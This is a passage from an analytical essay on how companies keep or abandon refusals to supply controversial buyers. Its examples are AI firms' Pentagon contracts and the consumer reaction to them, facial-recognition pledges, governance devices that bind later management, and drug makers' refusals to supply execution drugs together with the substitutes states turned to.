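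Google had also made protest harder to organise. The former engineer said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues did not know about the new deal because Google had never clearly announced that it was negotiating one. Most employees had a few days at best to campaign against it in 2026, compared with months in 2018, when they knew about the contract.

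The value of military work explains less about Google's decisions than it seems to. Google gave up the Maven contract when it was worth only a few million dollars, but leaked emails from the time show that its sales staff expected as much as $250 million a year. The data company Palantir took over the work, which has since become a $13 billion programme. The Pentagon is now a larger customer of Google, and three million of its personnel have access to Gemini. Even so, the sums are small compared with Google's yearly revenue of about $400 billion.

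Rivals were also willing to take military work in 2018, so their willingness alone cannot explain the change. The difference in 2026 was that the Pentagon had shown, through its treatment of Anthropic two months before Google signed, that it would punish a supplier for refusing. Google could then tell its staff that holding out carried legal and commercial risks. In the earlier inequality, G had fallen and P had risen. Management's greater resolve, already visible when it deleted its weapons pledge in 2025, may be largely a result of these two changes rather than a separate cause.

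A decision Google made the same winter suggests that the loss of influence may not have been complete. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but on 11 February 2026 it told the government it was dropping out. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an ethics review.

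So internal objections could still stop a project when they came through a formal review of a specific weapon. The case is limited evidence, because Google may really have been short of engineers, leaving a contest is easier than refusing a large customer's standard terms, and the decision came before the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic. Still, an employee who wants to prevent a harmful sale may now achieve more on a review committee than with a petition. The drawback is that nobody outside the company hears about it. Google's withdrawal stayed private for more than two months, so it put no pressure on the companies still in the contest.

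### How consumers reacted to the Pentagon deals

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement on Saturday 28 February 2026, just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, used data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower to measure customers' reaction over the first few days. Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app that Saturday at almost four times the previous day's rate, and downloads fell by 13%. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in Apple's US App Store, and its in-app subscription revenue grew by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday.

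The changes behind these figures were smaller than they sound, because very few users delete an app on any given day. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States also fell by 13% on the Saturday but were only 2% below the previous week's level. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

The reaction lasted weeks by some measures and days by others. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT peaked in the week of 9–15 March, at about three times their average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, although ChatGPT's lead was still much narrower in June than it had been before the reaction. Futurism reports that uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier, and 132% higher in April. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because ChatGPT had gained many users in the meantime, and it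 passed one billion monthly users in May.

ChatGPT was losing market share before the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, or about two percentage points a month. By April it was 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a fall of 2.4 points a month. The boycott therefore hardly changed how fast ChatGPT's share fell. But Claude's share rose sharply, from 1.5% in January to 13.1% in April.

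Anthropic's refusal was not the only cause of that. Lee and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude rose from 124th place in Apple's store in late January to 42nd before its Super Bowl adverts in February. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in paying subscribers to late January and February, when Anthropic was also launching new products. But the new users seem to have stayed. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that card payments by 28 million American consumers show about 75% more of them paying for Claude in mid-May than in January, with growth continuing after the March spike.

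OpenAI's financial loss is harder to estimate. Someone who deletes the app may keep a subscription or go on using the website, and OpenAI has not published its cancellations. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* notes that QuitGPT, the main boycott campaign, claimed 2.5 million signatures. If all the signatories had cancelled $20 monthly subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 3% of the $20 billion a year it was taking in at the end of 2025. Most users pay nothing, so the true loss was probably a small fraction of that. The campaign also began in January, before the deal, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) found people citing another grievance, a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses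 Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) linked to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses.

The protest did win a concession. On 2 March, as users left and employees complained, OpenAI published the amendment that extended its surveillance limit to purchased data. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Customers and staff had reacted while the wording could still be changed, and OpenAI could meet their demand without giving up the contract.

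Google met much less resistance two months later, although its terms were reportedly weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune that he was disappointed by how little debate the terms caused. By then "any lawful use" was no longer news, and customers who wanted to boycott every company that had accepted it would have had few large suppliers left. The first company to cross a line faces the strongest backlash, which gives others a reason to wait.

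### Facial recognition after June 2020

The longest test of public attention began in June 2020, within three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

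In May 2019, Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition technology to governments unless the board found that it did not endanger civil rights. Only 2.4% of the votes supported it. A year later, within days of the largest protests in decades, the company did part of what critics had been asking for over the previous two years.

Amazon's promise has lasted longest beyond its original term. In May 2021 the company extended the ban until further notice, when few people were still paying attention. But Amazon's service terms limit the ban to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for finding missing people. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition software to search images for weapons, nudity and "other identifying information". Amazon replied that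 the software has many functions besides comparing faces. The ban also does not cover households, and in late 2025 Amazon's Ring doorbells began to recognise familiar visitors.

Microsoft tied its refusal to a law that Congress has not passed. This makes the refusal easy to keep, because it continues unless the company decides to end it. In May 2024 Microsoft added a similar ban to the rules for its Azure OpenAI service, forbidding facial recognition by or for American police departments. But the 2020 promise did not mention federal agencies. Days after Microsoft made it, the American Civil Liberties Union published emails showing that the company had tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018.

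IBM's later conduct is the hardest to reconcile with its announcement. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that it had signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office. The work began with fingerprints, and later stages were to include matching faces for immigration officials and police. IBM said it had kept its word, because the platform compares a suspect's photograph with a database and cannot pick faces out of live video. That defence relies on the words "general-purpose" and "mass surveillance", which most readers in 2020 would have overlooked.

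None of the three is known to have openly withdrawn its promise. The promises also cost the companies little revenue, since Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon and the specialist firms that dominate the market had promised nothing. Outsiders discovered the later contracts by reading a procurement notice and a government inventory of AI projects. A company that wants outsiders to keep checking can make their work easier by publishing each year which contracts it reviewed under the promise and how it interpreted the doubtful ones.

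### Pressure to drop a refusal

People who dislike a refusal can use the same kinds of pressure. In February 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the American retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling assault-style rifles in all its stores. Its chief executive, Ed Stack, later estimated that the decision had cost about $250 million in sales, roughly 3% of a year's total. The company kept its policy, partly because Stack controlled most of the shareholders' votes and angry investors could not remove him.

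Citigroup dropped its gun policy under pressure from politicians. A month after the Parkland shooting, the bank required retailers that banked with it to stop selling guns to people under 21 and to buyers who had not passed a background check. Texas passed a law in 2021 barring most public contracts with companies that discriminate against the gun industry. In 2023 the state's attorney general decided that Citigroup did, which shut the bank out of most of the state's municipal bond business. Citigroup ended the policy in June 2025, while the Trump administration was pressing banks to stop turning customers away on political grounds. By then the shooting had been out of the headlines for years, but the Texas law still applied to every new bond sale.

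In the same week that consumers were downloading Claude in protest at OpenAI, defence contractors were dropping it, as Booth reported for CNBC. More than 80% of Anthropic's business came from companies, so losing one contractor could cancel out the revenue from thousands of new subscribers at $20 a month. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, tried to limit the damage by telling customers that the Pentagon's designation covered only the use of Claude in work done directly under its contracts. Anthropic's annual revenue rate was approaching $20 billion, up from $14 billion a few weeks before, so the losses did not show in the total at the time, but a slower-growing company would have felt them more.

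## Binding the company's later management

Public pressure fades, so a company that wants its refusal to last also has to make the refusal hard for its own managers to repeal. The risky moments are fairly predictable. A new chief executive may not share the old one's objection, and a buyer may take over the product but drop the policy. A new market can make the refused business worth far more than when the company gave it up. If the policy is just a statement on a web page, someone can also edit it at any time.

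At AI companies, binding later management has often meant binding the same leaders after their circumstances changed, rather than binding new ones. Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it made its weapons pledge and when it deleted the pledge. Sam Altman at OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta also stayed in charge while their companies loosened their bans on military use.

### When the business is sold

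Lundbeck acquired pentobarbital when it bought Ovation in 2009. It sold the drug to the American drug maker Akorn in December 2011, less than six months after restricting its distribution. Lundbeck (2011) announced that Akorn would continue the restrictions as part of the deal, which covered three drugs and was worth at most $60 million. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by Fox News, that Lundbeck would have sold pentobarbital earlier but waited until it had restricted the drug's use in executions.

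The restrictions rested on two sets of promises. Hands Off Cain (2011), a group that campaigns against the death penalty, reported that each buyer had to sign a form promising to keep the drug for its own use, not to resell it without Lundbeck's written permission, and not to make it available for executions. Akorn then promised Lundbeck that it would keep the system going.

Lundbeck could presumably have sued if Akorn had broken that promise, but it kept little leverage. Akorn's *Asset Sale and Purchase Agreement* (2011) transferred the drug's trademark and regulatory approvals outright to Oak Pharmaceuticals, an Akorn subsidiary. Akorn guaranteed only two sections of the agreement, on the purchase price and the profits on a different drug. Lundbeck would earn no royalties on pentobarbital, so it could hardly have shown a financial loss if some went to a prison, and would have had to ask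 a court to forbid the sales. The new owner may also have gained the right to enforce the hospitals' promises, in which case it could have waived them. No patient, prisoner or campaign group is known to have had a right to object.

The limits seem to have held anyway. States that wanted pentobarbital turned to compounding pharmacies, which they would have had less reason to do if Akorn had been selling to them. But Lundbeck's condition covered only one drug. Akorn also made midazolam and hydromorphone. On the Death Penalty Information Center's *Lethal Injection* page, Akorn's first statement opposing their use in executions dates from March 2015, more than three years after the sale.

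Pfizer is not known to have accepted any such condition when it bought Hospira for $15.23 billion in 2015. Hospira's contracts with distributors would normally have continued after the sale, because only the company's shareholders had changed. But Hospira's ban was a company policy, which Pfizer could have weakened. Pfizer extended it instead, and the Associated Press called the new controls an "enhancement" of the earlier policy. The acquisition had the weakest known written protection and the best result, probably because sales to prisons were worth almost nothing to Pfizer and investors were already pressing it.

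When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's leaders made Google promise never to use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, according to TIME. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, said in Executive Functions' *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that this promise was a condition of the sale, as was an ethics committee separate from Google's management.

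Neither company has published the promise, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a contract term or an understanding. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that the two companies signed a related document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, before Google bought DeepMind. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a program that could do any intellectual task as well as a person. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But AGI did not yet exist, and the agreement may have had no bearing on selling ordinary AI products to an army.

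The people best placed to enforce these terms had reasons not to. All three of DeepMind's founders reportedly sat on the Ethics Board, but they had become Google employees, and Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. According to TIME, the board met only once. Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles of 2018, which ruled out weapons but not military customers. Hassabis campaigned privately for an independent oversight board between 2016 and 2019, and a bid for more autonomy failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI research team.

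By 2024 Google was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces through its cloud business. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders to cut off military users and set up a body that could keep them out. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to follow Google's terms. This was narrower than the earlier promise, which had limited how anyone could use the technology, not just what DeepMind built.

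### Three edits and the reasons for them

| Company and date | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", or espionage | The same ban, with an exception for defence and security agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and their contractors |
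| Google, February 2025 | No technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of refused uses; "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

OpenAI's best argument was that its old ban covered too much. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure. Few people would call this work harmful, but a spokesperson told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the word "military" ruled it out. OpenAI also said that ordinary people, who could now build their own versions of ChatGPT, needed rules that were easy to remember. It stressed that its rules barred everyone, including armies, from using its products to develop weapons or injure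 people.

But OpenAI could have fixed an overbroad ban by writing an exception instead of removing the whole phrase. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, told The Intercept that the company had exchanged a clear prohibition for "flexibility and compliance with the law". She expected language models' errors and biases to lead to civilian deaths if armies relied on the models. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, found the new wording vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. The old wording may not have had much effect either. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon, and some military staff already appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

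Meta's case was partly about democracies. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that one family of open models would probably become the world's standard, as Linux and Android had, whether or not the United States took part. China was investing heavily in its own models, and Clegg wanted the standard to come from a country committed to openness and accountability. He also listed practical uses, such as planning logistics, tracing terrorist funds and strengthening cyber defences. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair military aircraft faster.

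Clegg could have added the stronger argument that the ban mainly restrained people who respected licences, presumably including American agencies and their contractors. Reuters had reported days earlier that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama despite the ban. Keeping the ban would have put the more law-abiding armies at a disadvantage.

This is a good reason to let allied armies use the model but a poor one for leaving the permitted uses so open. Meta's exception depends on who the user is. Clegg's examples included planning operations and identifying adversaries' weaknesses, which are much closer to combat than aircraft maintenance is. He left it to the countries concerned to use AI ethically and lawfully. Meta could have kept a narrower ban, for instance on choosing targets without human approval, although it would have had no way to check compliance.

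In the post announcing its revised principles, Google argued that AI had gone from a niche research subject in 2018 to a technology as pervasive as mobile phones. Governments and standards bodies had also published frameworks that a company could follow instead of inventing its own. Google pointed to a global contest for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win, and said that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that "supports national security".

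The security argument is serious. After Google made its pledge in 2018, Russia invaded Ukraine, and both sides were using AI in drones. If the best engineers in democratic countries refuse all weapons work, authoritarian armies may gain an advantage, and the people those armies threaten will suffer. Someone who believes this could reasonably conclude that the pledge had become harmful.

But the argument does not explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance. A democracy can defend itself without surveillance that violates international norms. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025), three US senators complained that Google's post did not mention the deletion, and they asked the company to explain its decision. The letter identifies Hassabis as one of the two people who signed the post, eleven years after he had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition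 of selling his company.

Google's new test is also much harder to fail. The company now promises to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". Its 2018 post applied nearly the same test only to technologies that might cause harm in general and, in a separate list, ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. An outsider can see whether a company has built a weapon but can rarely prove that it weighed the benefits wrongly.

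### How 16 companies kept their promises to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report their models' limitations. Most of these commitments were not refusals to supply, but they are a useful test of whether AI companies keep public promises when there is no penalty for breaking them.

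*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

Scores averaged 53.3% and ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect the early signers had promised things they were already inclined to do.

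Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 got zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the others met all three indicators. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Half the companies scored zero there, which is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

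All the scores are based on documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The researchers left out leaks and press reports so that each company controlled the evidence used to score it. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have acted without disclosing it. This matters most for security, where some secrecy is sensible. The method can also be too generous, because a company got credit for a helpful step even if its other conduct worked against it.

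OpenAI ranked first even though it had dropped its ban on military use during the period studied. That ban was not among the commitments scored, so such a score reveals little about a refusal. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and suggest a progress report after six months. A company could write a refusal in the same way: "We sell no facial recognition to police forces, and each January we will publish a list of our police contracts and what they cover."

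### Devices that raise the cost of repeal

A company would do better to make repealing a refusal slow and public, and to require the consent of somebody who does not profit from the repeal, than to try to make repeal impossible. Some refusals are mistakes. Anthropic's blanket ban on political uses got in the way of civic education, and a charter that made the ban permanent would have kept the company from correcting it.

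In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) doubts that companies can bind themselves at all. He writes that voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient" and argues that only public institutions should settle questions such as whether AI may choose bombing targets. He points out that Anthropic's "constitution", which tells its Claude models to refuse some requests even from Anthropic, was not written for all the company's specialised models, including those it supplies to the military. Abiri is probably right that a law would be more durable. But his claim about voluntary principles is too strong, since in 2026 Anthropic kept two restrictions that were in its Pentagon contract even though they had become extremely inconvenient.

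**Charter terms.** A company's charter is its founding document, and directors generally need a shareholder vote to change it. It could state a refusal to supply a particular use and require, say, three-quarters of the votes to delete it. None of the refusals described so far is known to have had this protection. Anthropic's charter makes it a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but such a purpose is usually too general to forbid a particular sale. A charter also gives little protection in a takeover, because a buyer who owns all the shares can vote to remove the refusal.

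**Independent trustees.** Trustees can fill that gap if they hold a veto that a buyer cannot purchase. Since the news agency Reuters went public in 1984, a separate company run by trustees has held a special share that lets it outvote all other shareholders to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. The arrangement survived Reuters' takeover by the Canadian company Thomson in 2008, but the trustees first had to waive a rule that no shareholder could own more than 15%, which shows that trustees can also choose to give way. The arrangement also protects a principle other than a refusal to supply.

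AI companies' experience with independent overseers has been worse. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists that board and the panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work among a series of failed experiments in governing AI. Panel member Mike Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company director. He resigned in December 2017, reportedly because he thought the panel was mostly for show. Its chair, Julian Huppert, replied that members, unlike directors, were free to speak publicly about what they found.

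Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and help choose its board. The trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment on training in February 2026, but the trustees may have agreed with that decision. No public conflict has yet shown what they would do if they disagreed with management.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former DeepMind researcher Turner (2026) describes what happens when nobody has formal power to object. Before Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon, he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract limits and ways to oversee them. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Google had no duty to answer it, and by Turner's account nothing came of it. Turner also appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons, but that personal pledge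 bound nobody else. Turner doubts that Dean used his influence to stop the deal, but acknowledges that readers cannot check his account of private conversations.

A company can promise some months' **advance notice** before any weakening of a refusal takes effect. Objections are more useful before the change than after it, as OpenAI showed in March 2026 when it amended its Pentagon terms within days of an outcry. None of the three edits in the table tested this device, because no company had promised notice. In 2018, DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' warning before announcing that Google would take over its health business. Managers can repeal a notice rule before they weaken the refusal, so the rule should cover changes to itself and appear in customers' contracts as well as on a website.

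**Published revision histories.** OpenAI kept a public log of changes to its policy, but the log left out the most important change. In the entry for 10 January 2024, the company wrote only that the page was now "clearer" and gave "more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. A useful history shows the deleted words next to the new ones. This takes almost no effort and does not stop a repeal, but it lets outsiders find one without comparing old screenshots.

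Outside audits have a mixed record. Certification did not measurably reduce the chemical industry's emissions, but a Dutch government office, which had a specific promise to check, confirmed that Mylan had carried out its promised controls on execution drugs. The White House commitments had no auditor, so researchers had to infer compliance from company web pages. An auditor can establish whether a company is keeping a refusal but cannot stop it from changing the policy, so an audit protects against quiet neglect better than against open repeal.

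A promise can bind a company's later management if third parties can enforce it. The Bangladesh Accord is the best-tested example, since unions twice took brands to arbitration and won settlements. DeepMind's health business is a smaller example. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, but the public could not enforce this. The hospitals did have contracts, and DeepMind acknowledged that it could move these to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

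The seller of a business can use the same device. Lundbeck could have named a patients' group or a human rights charity in its contract with Akorn and given it the right to seek a court order. American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract if the parties intended the contract to benefit that outsider, and English law allows this if the contract provides for it. Lundbeck could also have kept an option to buy the drug back for a token price if Akorn ever knowingly supplied a prison. Such terms would probably have lowered the price Akorn was willing to pay.

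The choice of third party matters, because a customer that wants the forbidden use will never enforce a ban on it. Employees may be better placed to enforce one, since they often know what their company sells. Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepMind staff were trying through a union to force an end to the Pentagon's use of Google's AI. If a union won such a limit in a collective agreement, management could not repeal it alone while the agreement lasted, though the union could still trade it away for higher pay.

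## When the refused buyer finds another source

A company's refusal can last for years and still lose its effect if the buyer finds another source. By May 2016, all the approved makers of potential execution drugs had declared their opposition to this use, and none is known to have withdrawn it. Yet American states executed 47 people in 2025, more than in any year since 2009. They found substitutes, most of which created a new problem for the state or the prisoner.

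### Other drugs and foreign sellers

The easiest response was to change the drug. Hospitals use many drugs that can make a person unconscious, and prison officials could usually rewrite an execution protocol without a new law. After Hospira stopped making thiopental, states moved to pentobarbital, and some moved on to midazolam when Lundbeck restricted pentobarbital. In 2017 Florida replaced midazolam with another anaesthetic, etomidate. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) records 39 executions up to 19 November 2026. Of these, 20 began with etomidate, all in Florida, while 12 used pentobarbital alone and seven began with midazolam.

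These drugs had little or no record in executions. Midazolam is a sedative that doctors do not normally use alone to keep a patient unconscious during surgery. Ohio executed Dennis McGuire with midazolam and hydromorphone in 2014, and witnesses cited by The Intercept said he writhed and gasped for air. Lawyers for Ronald Heath argued that Florida had used expired etomidate in four executions and given too little in two, but the state executed him in February 2026, as the Death Penalty Information Center's *Florida's Outlier Status* (2026) recounts.

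Using pentobarbital alone avoids one fault of the old three-drug method, in which the paralytic could stop a prisoner from showing pain if the anaesthetic failed. But ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026) describes a dispute over whether pentobarbital itself causes suffering. Experts told a federal review in 2025 that fluid can build up in the lungs and make the prisoner feel suffocated. Other specialists, quoted in a later report by the Trump administration, said the prisoner loses consciousness first.

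Some states kept using their old drug by importing it. Georgia, California and Arizona bought thiopental from Dream Pharma, which worked from rented space at the back of a London driving school. One prisoner in Arizona and two in Georgia died with their eyes open after receiving thiopental linked to the same batch. The Arizona prisoner's lawyer, Dale Baich, later learned that the drug had almost certainly expired. If it had lost its strength, the prisoner may have been conscious but paralysed when the last drug stopped his heart, although open eyes do not prove this.

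Imports were also the easiest substitute for the federal government to block, because shipments have to pass through customs. Drug enforcement agents seized Georgia's thiopental in 2011. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration had to stop admitting unapproved thiopental. In 2015 federal officials at the Phoenix airport confiscated a shipment that Arizona had ordered from India, according to Pharmacy Times.

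### Compounding pharmacies and what they charge

A state that buys execution drugs from a compounding pharmacy does not need a foreign wholesaler or a drug maker's finished product, so the makers' contracts with distributors do not apply. Texas has relied on such pharmacies since 2013.

Most pharmacists want nothing to do with executions, and the national associations of pharmacists and of compounders both discourage members from taking part. The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Alabama contacted about 30 compounding pharmacies and all of them refused. One compounding pharmacist, Donnie Calhoun, said, "The last thing I want to do is help someone die." But a state needs only one pharmacy to agree, and Alabama continued executions without one, using midazolam and later nitrogen.

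The few willing suppliers can charge a great deal. Records released in 2016 showed that California prison officials knew of a compounding pharmacy that would charge between $133,080 and $150,000 per execution, more than 30 times the state's public estimate of $4,193. That was only a quote, and California has executed nobody since 2006. Utah spent $200,000 on pentobarbital for a single execution in 2024, and Indiana acknowledged in 2025 that it had spent $900,000 on the drug. Arizona paid less per dose by buying in bulk. According to records obtained by The Guardian, it spent $1.5 million in 2020 on 1,000 one-gram vials, or $7,500 for a five-gram dose.

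These prices have not stopped determined states. Even $200,000 is small compared with the cost of the trial and appeals in a capital case. The substitution formula predicts that a refusal will prevent least when the buyer is this determined.

The new problem was quality, because the Food and Drug Administration does not approve compounded drugs the way it approves manufacturers' drugs, and state inspection varies widely. Compounded drugs also tend to expire sooner, so a court delay of a few months can waste an expensive purchase.

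### How secrecy protects a supplier

After federal agents seized Georgia's thiopental, the state's prison department asked lawmakers to keep its suppliers secret. The resulting law, passed in March 2013, made the identity of anyone who makes, supplies, compounds or prescribes execution drugs a "confidential state secret". About a dozen states had secrecy laws by 2016. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *States Continue to Push for Execution Secrecy Amid Legal Challenges* (2026), every active death penalty state now has one. The centre gives no number, but the total is at least 23 if "active" covers all 27 states with the death penalty except the four that have suspended executions. Eleven states carried out executions in 2025.

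Secrecy reduces the chance that anyone finds out about a breach, which lowers the earlier estimate of the harm to the company. Customers can't boycott a pharmacy, for example, if they don't know which one it is.

South Carolina offers the best evidence that keeping suppliers' identities secret restores supply. The state executed nobody for more than a decade because it could not get lethal injection drugs. In 2023 it tightened its secrecy law, setting a penalty of up to three years in prison for revealing a supplier. It was then able to buy the drugs and resume executions.

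Three suppliers withdrew after their names became public. In 2013 public records identified Woodlands Compounding Pharmacy as the source of Texas's pentobarbital. The owner complained of hate mail, asked for the drugs back and stopped making them. In 2014 a pharmacy in Tulsa agreed not to supply Missouri for an execution after a prisoner's lawyers named it in a lawsuit. A Tennessee supplier broke off contact with the state in 2024 after its identity became known, according to ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026). However, Texas and Missouri soon found other sources, so exposing a supplier may not stop executions unless the next supplier also expects to be exposed.

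States say the laws protect suppliers from violence. A lawyer for Texas told an appeals court that pharmacies "don't have security details" and that anonymity was their only protection. Texas offered thin evidence of the danger, a strongly worded letter to Woodlands and a blog post with a picture of an exploding head. A small business that gets hate mail may still reasonably fear worse. But the laws also protect suppliers from criticism and lost business, which are lawful and which any other company has to accept when it sells something controversial.

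Prisoners bear much of the harm when states keep the source of execution drugs secret. A prisoner who wants to argue that a drug is likely to cause severe pain needs to know who made it and how. South Carolina has claimed that even a drug's manufacturing and expiry dates count as identifying information. Withholding those dates makes it hard for anyone outside the prison system to check whether the drug still works.

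### Nitrogen and firing squads

A state can also execute prisoners without drugs. In January 2024 Alabama became the first to execute a prisoner with nitrogen, which kills by displacing the oxygen he breathes. Law360's *Executions Rose In 2024 As Death Penalty Support Wanes* reports that Louisiana then adopted the method by law. Louisiana used nitrogen to execute Jessie Hoffman in March 2025, its first execution in about 15 years. Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year* attributes the pause to the lack of drugs.

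Airgas, Air Products and Matheson, three of the largest American gas producers, barred the use of their nitrogen in executions, as drug makers had done with their drugs. But nitrogen makes up 78% of the air and factories everywhere use it, so producers have even less control over it than drug makers have over a sedative. Alabama continued nitrogen executions through 2025.

A court has since restricted nitrogen executions more than the suppliers did. *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026) reports that witnesses saw signs of pain and distress in every nitrogen execution in Alabama. In June 2026 a federal judge held that the state's nitrogen protocol was cruel and unusual punishment and barred Alabama from using it on Jeffery Lee. It was the first time a federal court had found any execution method unconstitutional under the Supreme Court's current test. Alabama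 appealed, but in September it executed Lee with drugs, starting with midazolam, so by then it did not need nitrogen to get around a drug shortage.

Firing squads need no medical supplier. South Carolina used one to execute Brad Sigmon in March 2025. Idaho made the firing squad its main execution method in July 2026, after spending almost $1 million on a new execution chamber. It now has to find shooters instead of drugs, and plans to recruit six police officers and keep their names secret. Idaho's lawmakers acted after staff spent an hour in 2024 failing to insert an intravenous line into Thomas Creech, so the drug makers' refusals were not the only reason for the change.

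Neither method has replaced lethal injection. States used firing squads for only six of the 1,666 executions from 1977 to mid-May 2026, and all the executions on the 2026 list used drugs.

### What the refusals prevented

Annual executions fell by about three quarters between 2010 and 2021 and then more than quadrupled by 2025. The 2010 and 2021 figures come from the Death Penalty Information Center's *Facts About the Death Penalty* (2026), and the 2025 figure comes from its *Executions and Stays 2026* (2026).

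| Year | Executions | Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 46 | 2016 | 20 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2011 | 43 | 2017 | 23 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2018 | 25 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2019 | 22 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2020 | 17 | 2026, to 3 December | 40 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2021 | 11 | | |

Much of the long fall in executions probably had causes other than the drug makers' refusals. Executions had already dropped from 98 in 1999 to 52 in 2009, before any manufacturer controlled its distribution. The pandemic also held down the totals for 2020 and 2021.

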